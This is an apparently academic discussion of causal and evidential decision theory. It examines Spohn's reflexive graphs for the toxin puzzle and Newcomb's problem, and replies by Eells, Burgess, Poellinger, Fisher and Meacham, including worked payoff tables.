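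Spohn uses a version with a reward of $10,000 and a mind-reading device called a cerebroscope. He first draws the ordinary causal graph. Let D be drinking or not drinking, F how you feel afterwards, C the reading of the cerebroscope, and R the reward. The arrows are:

- D → F
- C → R

No arrow connects D to the reward, so you should not drink. But the graph omits your intention. Spohn adds a variable D* for the whole state of mind that determines what you do, including your beliefs, your desires and the intention they lead to. He calls D* a decision node and D an action node. A graph that includes the agent's own decision nodes is called a reflexive decision graph.

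If you put off the decision until you are standing in front of the glass, the only new arrow is D* → D. The cerebroscope has already finished, and not drinking is still best. But the scientist in Spohn's version asked you to decide before midnight, and an early decision influences the reading as well as the act:

- D* → D
- D* → C
- D → F
- C → R

Suppose that you would pay $500 to avoid the sickness and that the cerebroscope never makes a mistake. Deciding to drink is then worth $9,500, and deciding not to drink is worth nothing. So, according to Spohn, you decide to drink, and at noon you empty the glass without reconsidering.

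At noon you are tempted to reconsider and save yourself $500 worth of sickness. Spohn excludes this by using a strong notion of deciding, on which a person who has decided also intends not to reconsider. If you expect to decide again about the same act, he argues, you haven't decided yet. He therefore allows each action node only one decision node. He accepts that people change their minds. A woman may sincerely promise to marry a man and firmly refuse two weeks later, and an outside observer would count two decisions, but she could not have been planning to refuse when she promised.

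As Spohn points out, people often make a plan in the evening and simply carry it out in the morning. But such plans usually still look sensible in the morning, and drinking the toxin doesn't. Kavka had allowed that you could win the money if you took pride in never releasing yourself from a promise to yourself, but he stipulated that you are not such a person. Spohn's notion of deciding seems to make every rational agent such a person. If he is right about rationality, he has solved the puzzle. Kavka could reply that having to ignore her reasons at noon doesn't make an agent more rational.

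Spohn also has a general reason for adding decision nodes. Suppose he has lost his glasses. The best plan would be to look in his office if they are in the office and in the fridge if they are in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. His act can depend only on what he knows when he acts, and therefore on his state of mind at that time. People also predict their own later acts much as they predict other people's, by working out what they will believe and want. A model that represents these facts has to include the states of mind that produce the acts.

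### Four graphs of Newcomb's problem

Spohn draws four graphs of Newcomb's problem. B is the act of taking one box or both, P is the prediction, and M is the money. B* is the decision that produces the act, and X is an unspecified common cause. Graphs with a star in their name include B*.

| Graph | Arrows | Recommended choice |
|---|---|---|
| NP1 | B → M, P → M | Both boxes |
| NP1* | X → P, X → B*, B* → B, B → M, P → M | Both boxes |
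| NP2* | B* → B, B* → P, B → M, P → M | One box |
| NP2 | B → P, B → M, P → M | One box |

NP1 is the usual graph, with no arrow between the act and the prediction. NP1* comes from Eells. In *Rational Decision and Causality*, he thought that taking both boxes was correct but that two-boxers were wrong to give up the evidential formula, because it recommends both boxes when a self-aware agent applies it.

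Spohn argues that, whatever the common cause X is, it can make a rational person take one box only by giving her beliefs and desires in light of which one-boxing looks best. Its influence must therefore pass through B*. If she knows her own beliefs and desires, she already has all the evidence about X that her act could provide. Her knowledge of B* then screens off the prediction from the act, so she learns nothing more about the prediction from her act. Huttegger explains that philosophers call such knowledge a "metatickle", by analogy with a tickle in the little finger that reliably shows whether the million is there.

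The 1,000 players can illustrate this. Suppose that a player's state of mind nearly always leads to the matching act. If a player finds that her state of mind favours one box, she belongs to a group in which about 90% have the million. Her chance of having the million is then 0.9 whether she takes one box or both, so taking both is worth $1,000 more. If she finds that it favours both boxes, her chance is 0.1 either way, and taking both is again worth $1,000 more. EDT then agrees with CDT that she should take both. Neal's condition about self-knowledge excludes this result by stipulation, but if Eells was right, a rational player who knows her own mind can't satisfy that condition.

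Huttegger finds a gap in the argument, because it isn't clear whether the relevant beliefs and desires are the ones the player starts with or the ones she reaches by deliberating. The figures above have the same problem. If a player follows the evidential formula and finds that her state of mind favours one box, she will calculate that she should take both, so her state of mind will change.

Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, raised a different difficulty. Self-knowledge screens off what a person chooses, but she may slip and do something else. He discussed an example by Bas van Fraassen in which two prisoners must each decide whether to inform on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does. Their choices are correlated, and so are their slips, so if one means to inform but accidentally keeps quiet, the other probably does the same. However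 well a prisoner knows his own mind, his act remains evidence of what the other does, and EDT again advises silence.

Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defended the evidential theory by making assumptions about rational deliberation. Armendt reports that they required the agent to believe that the direction of any slip between her decision and her act is random with respect to the outcome. They argued that standards of rational choice would not apply to an agent whose act would match the outcome however she deliberated. Armendt answered that slips can be correlated with the outcome while deliberation remains mostly effective, which seems right. Spohn avoids the problem by definition, since the only arrow into an act in a reflexive decision graph comes from its decision node. His theory therefore doesn't cover a predictor who foresees slips as well as decisions.

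Spohn himself proposes that the common cause, X, may be the decision itself, B*. Replacing X with B* gives NP2*, which has the same shape as the toxin graph with the early decision. The decision must then come before the forecast. In the usual story the player seems to decide only at the boxes, but Spohn thinks a rational player was committed to one box all along. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

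Eells's screening-off still holds in NP2*. If the player knows that she has decided on one box, her chance of the million is 0.9 whichever act she performs, and she would gain $1,000 by reaching for both. Spohn also accepts Eells's requirement that the agent know her own decision situation. He reaches a different verdict because the forecast in NP2* is an effect of the decision. While deliberating, she has to count the million among the consequences of her decision, and once she has decided, she doesn't calculate again.

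### Deleting the decision node

NP2* violates both of Spohn's principles, because the act has a cause and the agent can assign it a probability. He therefore needs to show that NP2* corresponds to an ordinary model that obeys them. The agent also knows which decision situation she is in, and that situation is one of the values of B*. If it were the whole reflexive model, the model would contain itself. Spohn avoids this circularity by identifying the situation with a smaller model, which he obtains by deleting B*.

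When we delete a variable from a causal graph, the correlations it produced among the other variables remain, and new arrows have to represent them. For example, falling air pressure lowers the barometer and later brings a storm. If we leave the pressure out of the graph, the rule is to draw an arrow from the earlier variable, the barometer, to the later one, the storm, even though barometers don't cause storms. For Spohn, an arrow always depends on which variables are in the graph, and in a small graph it may stand for an omitted intermediate step or an omitted common cause.

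He applies a modified version of this procedure, the truncated reduction, to NP2*:

1. Start with B* → B, B* → P, B → M and P → M.
2. Delete B* and its two arrows, which leaves B → M and P → M.
3. Because B* was a common cause of the act and the prediction, draw the arrow B → P, whatever their order in time.
4. Cut any arrows that run into the act. In this case there are none.

The result is NP2, with the arrows B → P, B → M and P → M. NP2 satisfies both principles because nothing causes the act and the model requires no probabilities for the act.

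The direction of the new arrow determines whether the player should take one box or both. The usual rule would draw P → B, because the prediction came first. Step 4 would then remove that arrow and leave NP1, in which the player takes both boxes.

Spohn changes the rule because he thinks the date of the prediction makes no difference to the causal structure. Suppose a machine records the player's decision on Monday. She picks one box or both on Tuesday but may not open them until Thursday. The predictor could consult the recording on Monday evening or on Wednesday, and fill the opaque box accordingly. Either way, her decision causes both her act and the prediction. But the usual rule would keep the arrow from the act to the prediction if the predictor waited until Wednesday, whereas step 4 would remove it if he consulted the recording on Monday. Spohn thinks the only way to treat the two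 cases alike without losing the information about the common cause is to draw the arrow in both. A two-boxer could also treat them alike by removing it from both.

The arrow B → P, which Spohn calls a "shadow arrow", therefore appears only because B* is missing, and it doesn't represent backward causation. If we put B* back, two ordinary arrows that run forward in time replace it. If somebody forced the player to take both boxes at the last moment, the prediction would be the same. The arrow represents only how the prediction varies with acts that come from her own decision.

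The same procedure doesn't support one-boxing in every reflexive graph. In NP1*, the decision influences only the act. Deleting B* connects X to the act, truncation then removes that connection, and deleting X leaves NP1.

However, the order in which one leaves things out can matter. Suppose that in NP1* the player decides before the forecast and forgets to include X. The usual rule for a missing common cause then produces an arrow from the earlier decision to the later forecast, which turns NP1* into NP2*. She would take one box, although she would have taken both if she had remembered X. So before she relies on that arrow, she must include every common cause she knows of that affects both her decision and the forecast. The story doesn't say whether the predictor examines the player's decision or only the character that led to it.

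Now suppose the predictor does respond to the decision, his forecast is right 90% of the time for either decision, and the player always carries out her decision. The chance of the million is then 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. The causal formula therefore gives the same values as EDT: $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. The four lines below could all describe players from the same group of 1,000, since the records contain only how often each act went with the million.

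| What the player believes | Million if she takes one box | Million if she takes both | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her character is the common cause, and she cuts the arrow into her act | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| As Eells assumes, and she knows that her state of mind favours one box | 0.9 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| As Eells assumes, and she knows that her state of mind favours both | 0.1 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |
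| Her decision is the common cause, as Spohn proposes | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |

A simpler calculation gives the figures in the last line. No arrows run into the decision B* in NP2*, so one can intervene on it directly. Setting B* to "one box" makes the player take one box and gives her a 0.9 chance of the million, while setting it to "both" gives her a 0.1 chance. Applying the causal formula to decisions instead of acts therefore recommends one-boxing in this graph, even without the shadow arrow. The reduction also lets Spohn say that the act of one-boxing is itself rational by the ordinary rule for acts.

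This works because the player makes one decision and performs one act. Spohn says nobody knows the correct general rule for agents who make several decisions in a row.

### Three smokers

Spohn tests his account on three versions of the smoking case. In the version that matches reality, smoking causes cancer, so people shouldn't smoke. The second is the familiar case of the smoker's gene, which has the structure of NP1*, and Spohn tells the smoker to go ahead. In the third, smoking is again harmless, but the desire to smoke causes cancer by some other route. The desire is a common cause of smoking and cancer, just as the decision is a common cause in NP2*. Spohn says a rational person who knew this would not smoke and would not even have the desire.

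In the earlier smoking example, the better choice depends on the causal structure. If a gene causes the cancer, smoking is better by 1, as before. If the desire causes it, deleting the desire leaves a shadow arrow from smoking to cancer, and the causal formula gives EDT's values, −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. Horgan and Price had to add restrictions to keep their arguments from implying that the smoker with the gene should abstain. Spohn needs no such restriction, because his graphs already distinguish her case from that of the player whose decision influences the forecast.

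Spohn's verdict on the harmful desire is less convincing if the smoker already has it. Giving up cigarettes won't undo the harm, so she may as well smoke. His advice makes sense for someone who can still avoid having the desire, but people have less control over their desires than over their decisions. A story in which *deciding* to smoke causes cancer would suit his purpose better and be closer to the toxin puzzle.

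The smoking cases also support Spohn's claim that his theory is causal. He admits that NP2 looks like evidential decision theory, since its arrow from act to prediction represents a correlation. But he counts a correlation only when the agent's decision is its common cause, and every arrow in NP2* is an ordinary causal one. An evidential decision theorist would also count a correlation that came from a gene the smoker couldn't detect. Spohn adds that two-boxing can't define causal decision theory, because Eells used the evidential formula to recommend two-boxing and philosophers still classify his theory as evidential.

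A two-boxer can agree that if a decision influences the forecast, the causal formula should account for that influence, and she would give the same advice as Spohn to someone who hasn't yet met the predictor. She disagrees with Spohn about whether a player who first hears of the boxes after the forecast can still be making the decision that influences it.

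## Is Spohn's early decision really part of Newcomb's problem?

In the usual story, the player learns the rules in front of the boxes, thinks about them and then makes up her mind. Spohn's graph, however, requires a decision that already existed when the predictor made his forecast. Nobody in Newcomb's problem asks the player for an early decision, as the scientist does in the toxin puzzle.

### Deciding without noticing

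Spohn calls this the misleading part of the story. He answers that a player who starts deliberating late need not decide late, because deliberation sometimes reveals a commitment she already had. In the same way, he says, you probably believe that there are no polar bears in Africa, although you may never have asked yourself about it. He suggests that a rational player was committed to one box all along, simply by being rational, and that the predictor noticed her steady rationality. He admits that this sounds strange, but insists that if it is a weak part of his account of the boxes, it is the only one, and that it doesn't affect his account of the toxin.

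His answer is more plausible for some players than for others:

| When the player settles the question | What the predictor can read | What Spohn's method recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast, knowing that the game is coming | Her decision | One box |
| Before the forecast, while thinking about the problem in general | Her decision, if she would apply it to a real game | One box |
| At the boxes, having never heard of the problem | Her character and habits of thought | Both boxes |

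The player in the last row may have had a tendency to reach a certain conclusion, but that is different from having reached it. Most people would answer 408 if given time to multiply 17 by 24, but they don't believe the product is 408 before they work it out.

Spohn's own model also makes it hard to say that this player had already decided. It requires an agent to know which decision situation she is in when she decides, and that situation includes her beliefs about the options. Someone who has never heard of the boxes has no beliefs about them. If Spohn relaxed this requirement, the early "decision" would be a character trait that later leads to a decision, as in Eells's graph, and Spohn agrees that Eells's graph supports taking both boxes.

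It doesn't help either to say that the player was committed "simply by being rational". If two-boxing is rational, a rational player was committed to taking both boxes all along. Spohn needs his graph to show that one-boxing is rational, so he can't assume that one-boxing is rational to show that the graph applies.

Even if the agent decides early, the predictor may base its prediction on something other than her decision. Viger and colleagues describe a game show in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and correctly predicts that she will take both boxes. If she had privately decided on one box, she would have given the same answer and found the opaque box empty. The oracle responded to her training, which may also have influenced her decision, so the causal graph is again Eells's.

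Viger and colleagues offer Spohn what they call a friendly amendment. They think it is artificial to place the decision at any single moment, because a player may change her mind several times after the interview. So they treat the decision as a process and Spohn's common cause as its first stage. The amendment fits the story better but weakens Spohn's argument. The player can't choose the first stage once she is standing at the boxes. And if she didn't know about the boxes during that stage, it is hard to see how the stage differs from her earlier character.

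### Burgess's two stages

In *The Newcomb problem* (2004), the philosopher Simon Burgess accepts that an early commitment can influence the forecast, but he still defends two-boxing. He divides the game at the moment when the predictor obtains the information he will use. Before then, the player can influence whether the predictor puts the million in the box, so she should commit to one-boxing. Afterwards, the evidence supports taking both boxes. If the predictor interviews her on Monday and fills the box on Wednesday, a resolution she makes on Tuesday comes too late.

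Burgess argues that at the later stage she should calculate with the evidence she actually has. The expected outcome of one-boxing looks good because it is based on evidence that she would have only if she took one box, and that evidence is hypothetical while she is deliberating. On her actual evidence, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one.

An evidential decision theorist will ask why she should ignore what her act would reveal when she estimates its outcome. Eells's answer was that a player who knows her own mind has already taken this evidence into account. Without a reason like this, Burgess's rule just assumes that the probability of the million is the same for both acts.

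Spohn and Burgess would give the same advice to someone who hasn't yet met the predictor, but they disagree about what she has reason to do at the boxes. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares the problem to the toxin puzzle and concludes that you can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. Spohn doesn't separate these reasons, because by his definition someone who has decided will not reconsider.

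Burgess's advice is hard to follow if the player expects to reason as he does once she faces the boxes. She would then expect to take both, and a good predictor would expect this too. Viger and colleagues describe a player who convinces herself that she will take one box, infers that the oracle must have been convinced too, and switches at the last moment. They argue that such a player shows signs that she will switch, so the opaque box will usually be empty. To win the million, she needs a commitment that she will keep even when she sees no further reason to. Spohn's definition of deciding requires such a commitment but doesn't explain how she can form one.

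### Which way should the arrow point?

Even if the player decided before the prediction and the predictor responded to her decision, Spohn still has to delete the decision from the graph and draw an arrow from the act back to the prediction.

Under the usual rule for a common cause left out of the graph, the arrow would instead run from the prediction to the act. The agent would cut this arrow, as she cuts every arrow into her act, and taking both boxes would again be better. So an early decision is not enough to make the *act* of one-boxing best in the smaller graph.

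Spohn also needs to reverse the arrow. His theorem supports the usual rule, under which the smaller graph includes every arrow needed to represent the remaining probabilities. But the theorem doesn't cover the reversal, because it assumes that arrows follow the order of time.

Spohn writes that "we had no choice here but to assume the anomalous backward arrows", but it would be just as consistent to always remove the arrow, whatever the date of the forecast, as to always draw it. His argument therefore depends on whether the agent should keep the information that her act and the forecast share a cause.

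A poker game shows why an agent should sometimes treat an earlier event as depending on her later act. Suppose a player with a weak hand can fold at no cost or bluff. If she bluffs, she wins $100 when her opponent believes her and loses $50 when he doesn't. When she decides to bluff, her face reveals it to her opponent 80% of the time, before she has moved any chips. Bluffing is then worth 0.2 × $100 − 0.8 × $50 = −$20, so she should fold. But if she treated his suspicion as independent of her bet and put its probability at 0.3, bluffing would seem to be worth 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $50 = $55. Spohn gets the right answer by drawing an arrow from the bet back to the suspicion. He says his whole argument depends on decisions having such side effects, and points out that we constantly read people's intentions from their faces and gestures.

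Suppose she decides to fold, her face stays calm, and she then thinks of bluffing after all. The new decision would also show in her face, because her opponent is still watching. But a player who reconsiders in front of Newcomb's boxes is no longer being watched, because the predictor has already collected his information. The backward arrow is correct for a decision that the predictor can still detect and wrong for one made later, so Spohn did have a choice about the arrow.

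### Poellinger's undirected link

Poellinger (2012), in *Concrete Causation*, agrees with Spohn that the agent should take one box but rejects his graph. He objects that Spohn adds a predisposition that isn't in Nozick's story, and turns deciding into discovering what one was already inclined to do. He also asks what the backward arrow in the smaller graph stands for. If it stands for the decision as a common cause, he sees an infinite regress, because that decision contains the smaller graph. If it stands for some obscure past event, the agent can't test her options by varying it, and she is reasoning evidentially.

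Spohn can answer the charge of regress, because the backward arrow summarises two forward arrows in the fuller graph, and those need no further explanation. The objection about discovery is more serious, because a player who is only finding out what she decided last week can't treat that decision as still open.

Poellinger's own graph has separate variables for the prediction and for the filling of the box. The player's decision leads to her act, and the prediction determines whether the predictor fills the box. Between the act and the prediction he draws an undirected link, which he calls an epistemic contour. It represents the knowledge that the two always match, and information can pass along it both ways. When the player intervenes on her act, she cuts the arrow from her decision to the act but leaves this link in place. Setting the act to "one box" therefore implies that the box contains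 the million, while setting it to "both" implies that she will get only $1,000.

*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* (Poellinger 2013), a later reply to Spohn, presents this approach as closer to Nozick's story. It does avoid the problem of timing. The player doesn't need to have decided early, because the prediction matches her final act however often she has changed her mind.

However, a one-to-one link implies that the predictor is never wrong, while Nozick says only that he is almost certainly right. The rule that an intervention leaves the link in place also assumes what a two-boxer denies. Like Horgan, Poellinger holds the match between act and prediction fixed, because, he says, a prediction is an image of the act it predicts. But a psychologist bases his forecast on what the player was like when he examined her, and the forecast would stay the same if somebody pushed her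 hand towards the other choice.

Poellinger treats medical versions of the problem differently. He expects research to reveal a true common cause in most of them, and he thinks free deliberation would cancel its influence. But research might also reveal a common cause behind the predictor's success, and then his argument would seem to favor taking both boxes. His case for one-boxing is therefore strongest when nobody can explain that success.

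### Is a decision an intervention?

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), traced much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory to the difference between the probability of the million given that the player takes one box and its probability given an intervention that makes her take one box. According to Stern's *Decision and Intervention* (2019), they argued that both theories can follow the same rule of maximising conditional expected utility. This rule gives causal advice to an agent who regards herself as intervening and evidential advice to one who doesn't.

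The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* explains the idea with an experiment in which people take something because the experimenters pay them to, while others might take it because they care about their health. The payment is independent of how much the participants care about their health, so it acts as an intervention, and their behaviour is no evidence of how much they care.

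For the 1,000 players from the discussion of Spohn, two-boxing is better by $1,000 if a player's choice is an intervention, and one-boxing is better by $799,000 if her choice comes from her character in the usual way.

Most people's reasons for choosing are not like a payment from an experimenter. If the predictor does well with people who think carefully, then whatever moves a careful player to choose is probably connected with what the predictor read, which suggests that she isn't intervening. But the same is true of a smoker whose gene influences her in a way she can't detect, and she would then have to give up a harmless pleasure. A causal decision theorist will say that both women should think of themselves as intervening, because they are deciding what to do, not predicting it. Glymour and Meek take no position on this, so their framework shows where the two sides disagree but doesn't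 settle which is right.

Stern adds that an agent can reasonably be unsure whether she is intervening. If the player averaged the two sets of values, she should take one box if she thought there was more than a 1 in 800 chance that she wasn't intervening. But Stern argues that an average over two cases doesn't distinguish between different ways of failing to intervene. For example, a smoker might be moved by advertising or by the gene, and only the gene is connected with cancer. Stern concludes that the most natural extension of Glymour and Meek's framework fails and proposes a more general theory.

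In interventionist terms, Spohn's player intervenes on her decision, which then causes both her act and the forecast. This differs from intervening on the act alone and from not intervening at all. But it requires that nothing the predictor read also influenced her decision. If her character influenced both the forecast and her decision, for example, she isn't intervening on her decision.

A related dispute is whether an agent can assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. Wlodek Rabinowicz examined the arguments against doing so in "Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?" (2002). According to Spohn, Rabinowicz thought the stronger of Spohn's two arguments was that such probabilities make no difference to which act is best. Fusco's woman in Hoboken is a possible counterexample, since staying looks better to her the more confident she is that she will stay. In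 Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer's confidence about what she will choose wouldn't matter to her, because taking both boxes gains her $1,000 whatever the forecast was. Even if Spohn is right to exclude these probabilities, that doesn't support his graph over the usual one, because neither graph contains any.

### A new theory or a different problem?

Spohn keeps the causal formula but applies it to a different graph. That graph describes a player's situation better than the usual one if she decided before the predictor examined her and he responded to her decision. If she first hears of the boxes after the prediction, Spohn's method recommends taking both. He has therefore mostly redescribed the problem, and two-boxers can accept his description of the cases it fits.

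Spohn revises the usual theory by not allowing the player to make a second decision at the boxes. He mentions two approaches to planning: in *sophisticated choice*, an agent plans around what she expects to prefer later, and in *resolute choice*, she sticks to her plan even if she later prefers something else. He thinks a general rule for his models would combine elements of both. If we added a second decision at the boxes, a sophisticated player would foresee that she would then take both, so she couldn't sincerely decide on one box beforehand. To take one box, she must therefore be resolute as well as decide early, and Spohn's graphs don't show that it is rational to be resolute.

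## What if dispositions or plans are judged instead of single acts?

Spohn's player has to stick to an early decision even though she could gain $1,000 by abandoning it when she reaches the boxes. Some philosophers would say that she does not need to justify the act separately. They ask which disposition or plan works best, and call an act rational if it comes from that disposition or plan. Justin Fisher developed such a theory for dispositions, and Christopher Meacham developed one for plans.

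### Fisher's critical point

The philosopher David Gauthier anticipated both. In 1986 he proposed that a disposition for making decisions is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. He added that if adopting a disposition is rational, so is acting on it later. Greene (2018) restates this for plans in *Success-First Decision Theories*, saying that if following a plan maximises expected utility at some time, the agent should later carry it out.

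Greene points out that Gauthier doesn't say when to evaluate a plan. Before the predictor examines the player, the best plan is to take one box, but afterwards it is to take both, so the proposal can support either choice.

Fisher took up Gauthier's idea in an unpublished manuscript, *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, which commentators date to about 2002. Fisher's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists talks with that title from June 2002 to July 2005. He thought Gauthier's formulation had important problems and offered a more defensible one. Whatever else he wanted to repair, his version does fix the time. He calls it the critical point and defines it as the latest time before the choice "which would have been a natural opportunity for the normal shaping of dispositions". One can apply the theory in four steps:

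1. Find the critical point.
2. For each disposition the agent could have had then, work out what having it would have caused.
3. Pick the disposition with the best expected effects.
4. Do what someone with that disposition would do now.

A disposition here is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Someone who means to keep her promises but breaks them whenever that benefits her is not disposed to keep them. So a player can't benefit from a one-boxing disposition and still regularly take both boxes.

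Fisher's wording also suggests that the player need not have used the opportunity. Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990) is more demanding, because it requires an actual resolution. Greene notes that a player who first hears of the boxes after the prediction has had no chance to resolve anything, so under McClennen's theory she should take both boxes. She should also take both under Spohn's method, because she had decided nothing when the predictor examined her. But she did have dispositions, just as someone who has not yet multiplied 17 by 24 is already disposed to answer 408.

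### The boxes, the gene and the two prisoners

Fisher places the critical point in Newcomb's problem before the player visits the predictor. The player's disposition at that time influences both the prediction and her choice. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) represents the problem with the same causal graph. Causal decision theory intervenes on the action, while Fisher in effect intervenes on the disposition, which leaves the arrows from the disposition to the prediction and the action in place.

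Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about each disposition, and players act as they are disposed to. The disposition to one-box is then worth $900,000 and the disposition to two-box $101,000. EDT assigns the same values to the two acts, but here they measure the later effects of having each disposition.

Fisher also thought his theory handled the smoking case correctly. The gene is present from conception, before anyone has a natural opportunity to shape the smoker's dispositions, so a disposition to abstain would deprive her of a pleasure without lowering her risk. Greene reaches the same verdict by imagining an experiment that varies the decision theory people use, which changes how much they enjoy smoking but not how many get cancer. He treats one-boxing and smoking as the two most basic tests for any theory that judges agents by how well they do.

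The prisoner's dilemma is less straightforward. In the version that Schmidtz and Wright use, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Fisher considers players who are psychologically similar, and again places the critical point before the first events in the story. Whether cooperation is then best depends on why the players are similar. If your partner can read your disposition and responds to it correctly 90% of the time, the calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem, and a disposition to cooperate is best.

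But suppose you are alike because you went to the same school, and neither can observe the other. If you had left school with a different disposition, your partner's would not have changed. Cooperating then costs you $1,000 whatever he does. Schmidtz and Wright make a similar point about acts: the same reasoning may lead two like-minded people to cooperate, but each reaches that decision independently. Fisher could recommend cooperation here only if he placed the critical point before the schooling, so that a single influence shaped both players.

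### What work should "rational" do?

Fisher did not think that intuitions about such cases could decide between his theory and CDT. He proposed asking instead which theory better serves the purposes for which people in fact commonly use a notion of rationality, and he argued that his own does.

The force of this argument depends on what judgments of rationality are for. One plausible purpose is to teach people how to behave. Parents and teachers call some ways of acting sensible and others foolish, and their listeners apply the lesson in situations that nobody foresaw. If a community taught its children that two-boxing is rational, most of them would take both boxes, and a good predictor would leave the opaque box empty. A community that taught one-boxing would be richer. Fisher's theory seems better suited to this purpose, because teaching works by shaping dispositions.

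People also use the word "rational" to advise someone who already faces a choice, and here CDT has the advantage. A friend who has seen inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, and it would be strange for her to add that doing so is irrational. To establish that his theory does better overall, Fisher would have to show that using the word to teach matters more, or that people rarely need the advice CDT gives.

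A two-boxer can also agree that one-boxing is the better thing to teach but deny that it is rational. Fisher's argument depends on the claim that the most useful standard of rationality is the correct one, and the two-boxer can reject that claim without disputing his facts about how people use the word "rational".

### A forecast from before the player's birth

As defined, the critical point seems to fall within the agent's life. The computer scientist Gary Drescher objected that the prediction could be made earlier. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and a billion years ago the predictor recorded the universe's complete state, calculated what the agent would do and set the contents of the box accordingly. No disposition she has during her life influences that calculation. Fisher's theory would therefore seem to tell her to take both boxes, although people who take one still leave with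 the million.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then developing a rival called timeless decision theory, relayed the objection in an online discussion and turned it into a dilemma. Fisher needs some other theory to rank the dispositions. If he uses CDT, his theory won't recommend one-boxing when the forecast is made early enough. If he uses a theory that already recommends one-boxing, he doesn't need to appeal to dispositions.

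Tim Tyler, who defended Fisher in the same discussion, replied that the critical point can come earlier. Fisher had written that in Newcomb's problem it must come before anything settles the contents of the box. Tyler said that if the forecast came before the player existed, we should consider whatever later produced her. That system also had dispositions, in the broad sense of tendencies to behave in certain ways, and they caused hers.

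Tyler is right about what Fisher wrote, but Fisher was discussing the standard story, which takes place over a short time. Fisher also required the critical point to be a natural opportunity for the normal shaping of dispositions. A single time can meet both conditions in the standard story but not in Drescher's, because there was no natural opportunity to shape the player's character a billion years ago, so Tyler keeps one condition by giving up the other.

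Moving the point back also changes what the theory evaluates. Greene says that when a forecast precedes the agent's birth, we are testing an "agent generator" rather than her way of making decisions. Someone who made players for this game would have good reason to make one-boxers. But a player who finds herself at the boxes did not make herself, so it doesn't follow that she has a reason to take only one.

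The smoker's gene raises a more serious problem for Tyler. Suppose we place the critical point before the smoker's conception and ask what would follow if the world had then been disposed to produce a smoker. It would usually have done so by giving her the gene. With the earlier figures, the theory then implies, as EDT does, that she should abstain, so it loses one of the two answers that counted in its favor.

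Tyler therefore needs a rule that moves the critical point earlier for the boxes but not for the gene. Placing it before whatever settles the payoff gives the wrong answer for the gene, and placing it within the agent's life gives what he considers the wrong answer for Drescher's forecast. He could limit the move to cases where the earlier event depends on a calculation of how the agent will reason. But then that dependence would be the real reason to take one box, and the date of the critical point would hardly matter.

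Tyler also thought such cases had little practical importance, and that an agent with limited resources does well to ignore most of the universe. Both points are reasonable as advice about everyday decisions, but they are a weak defence of the theory, because Fisher tested it on Newcomb's problem, which hardly anyone will face either.

Fisher could instead accept Greene's view that forecasts made before the player's birth do not test her rationality, and let her take both boxes in those cases. Fisher's theory would then be consistent, but its advice would depend on when the predictor made the forecast. If the player didn't know the date, she could weigh the possibilities, as with the trapdoor. For a predictor that is right 90% of the time, a one-boxing disposition is better if the chance that the forecast came after the critical point is more than 1 in 800.

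### Meacham's plans

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, also considered a forecast made before the player was born. He was discussing agents who can bind themselves, meaning they can irrevocably commit to a course of action. Such agents can avoid some disasters that standard decision theory otherwise leads to, as in the following case.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, of which the first is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve faster and faster and finishes within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. No single piece can turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so both EDT and CDT tell her to accept each one. She eats the whole apple and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Taking only the first 100 pieces would have given her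 almost 1.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that this doesn't count against the standard theory, because Eve would do well if she could bind herself. Meacham answered that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, with more options. He also noted that binding doesn't always help, since a causal decision theorist who could bind herself would still take both boxes if the forecast preceded her birth.

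He proposed that an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do, whether or not she ever could. In his "cohesive decision theory", a comprehensive strategy is a complete plan that assigns an act to every possible combination of beliefs, desires and available options. The agent ranks these plans by their cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(plan) = Σ ic(wᵢ : plan) × iu(wᵢ)

Here the wᵢ are the ways the world might be, ic gives the agent's initial degrees of belief, and iu gives her initial utilities. The colon stands for either a causal or an evidential connection between the plan and the world. She then performs the act that the best plan assigns to her present situation.

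Critics asked Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by her initial beliefs when she now knows more. He replied that the plan already takes what she learns into account. A good plan might be to carry an umbrella if the forecast is rain and leave it at home otherwise. If the critics mean that acts are reasonable only when they maximise expected utility by the agent's current beliefs, he thinks they assume the theory he disputes. He adds that his own theory doesn't require willpower, foresight or earlier commitments.

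Ranking plans can give better results than either EDT or CDT. Meacham discusses a case from Arntzenius in which EDT does badly. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Whichever you hear, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because you would win more if you win and lose less if you lose. You would always bet on the Red Sox and should expect to lose $7 over the series. The plan of always betting on the Yankees has an expected gain of $7, so the evidential version of Meacham's theory recommends it.

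But neither version of his theory passes both of Greene's tests in every case.

| Version | Forecast made during her life | Forecast made before her birth | Smoker's gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | One box | Abstain, if the gene influences which plan she follows |
| Causal | One box | Both boxes | Smoke |

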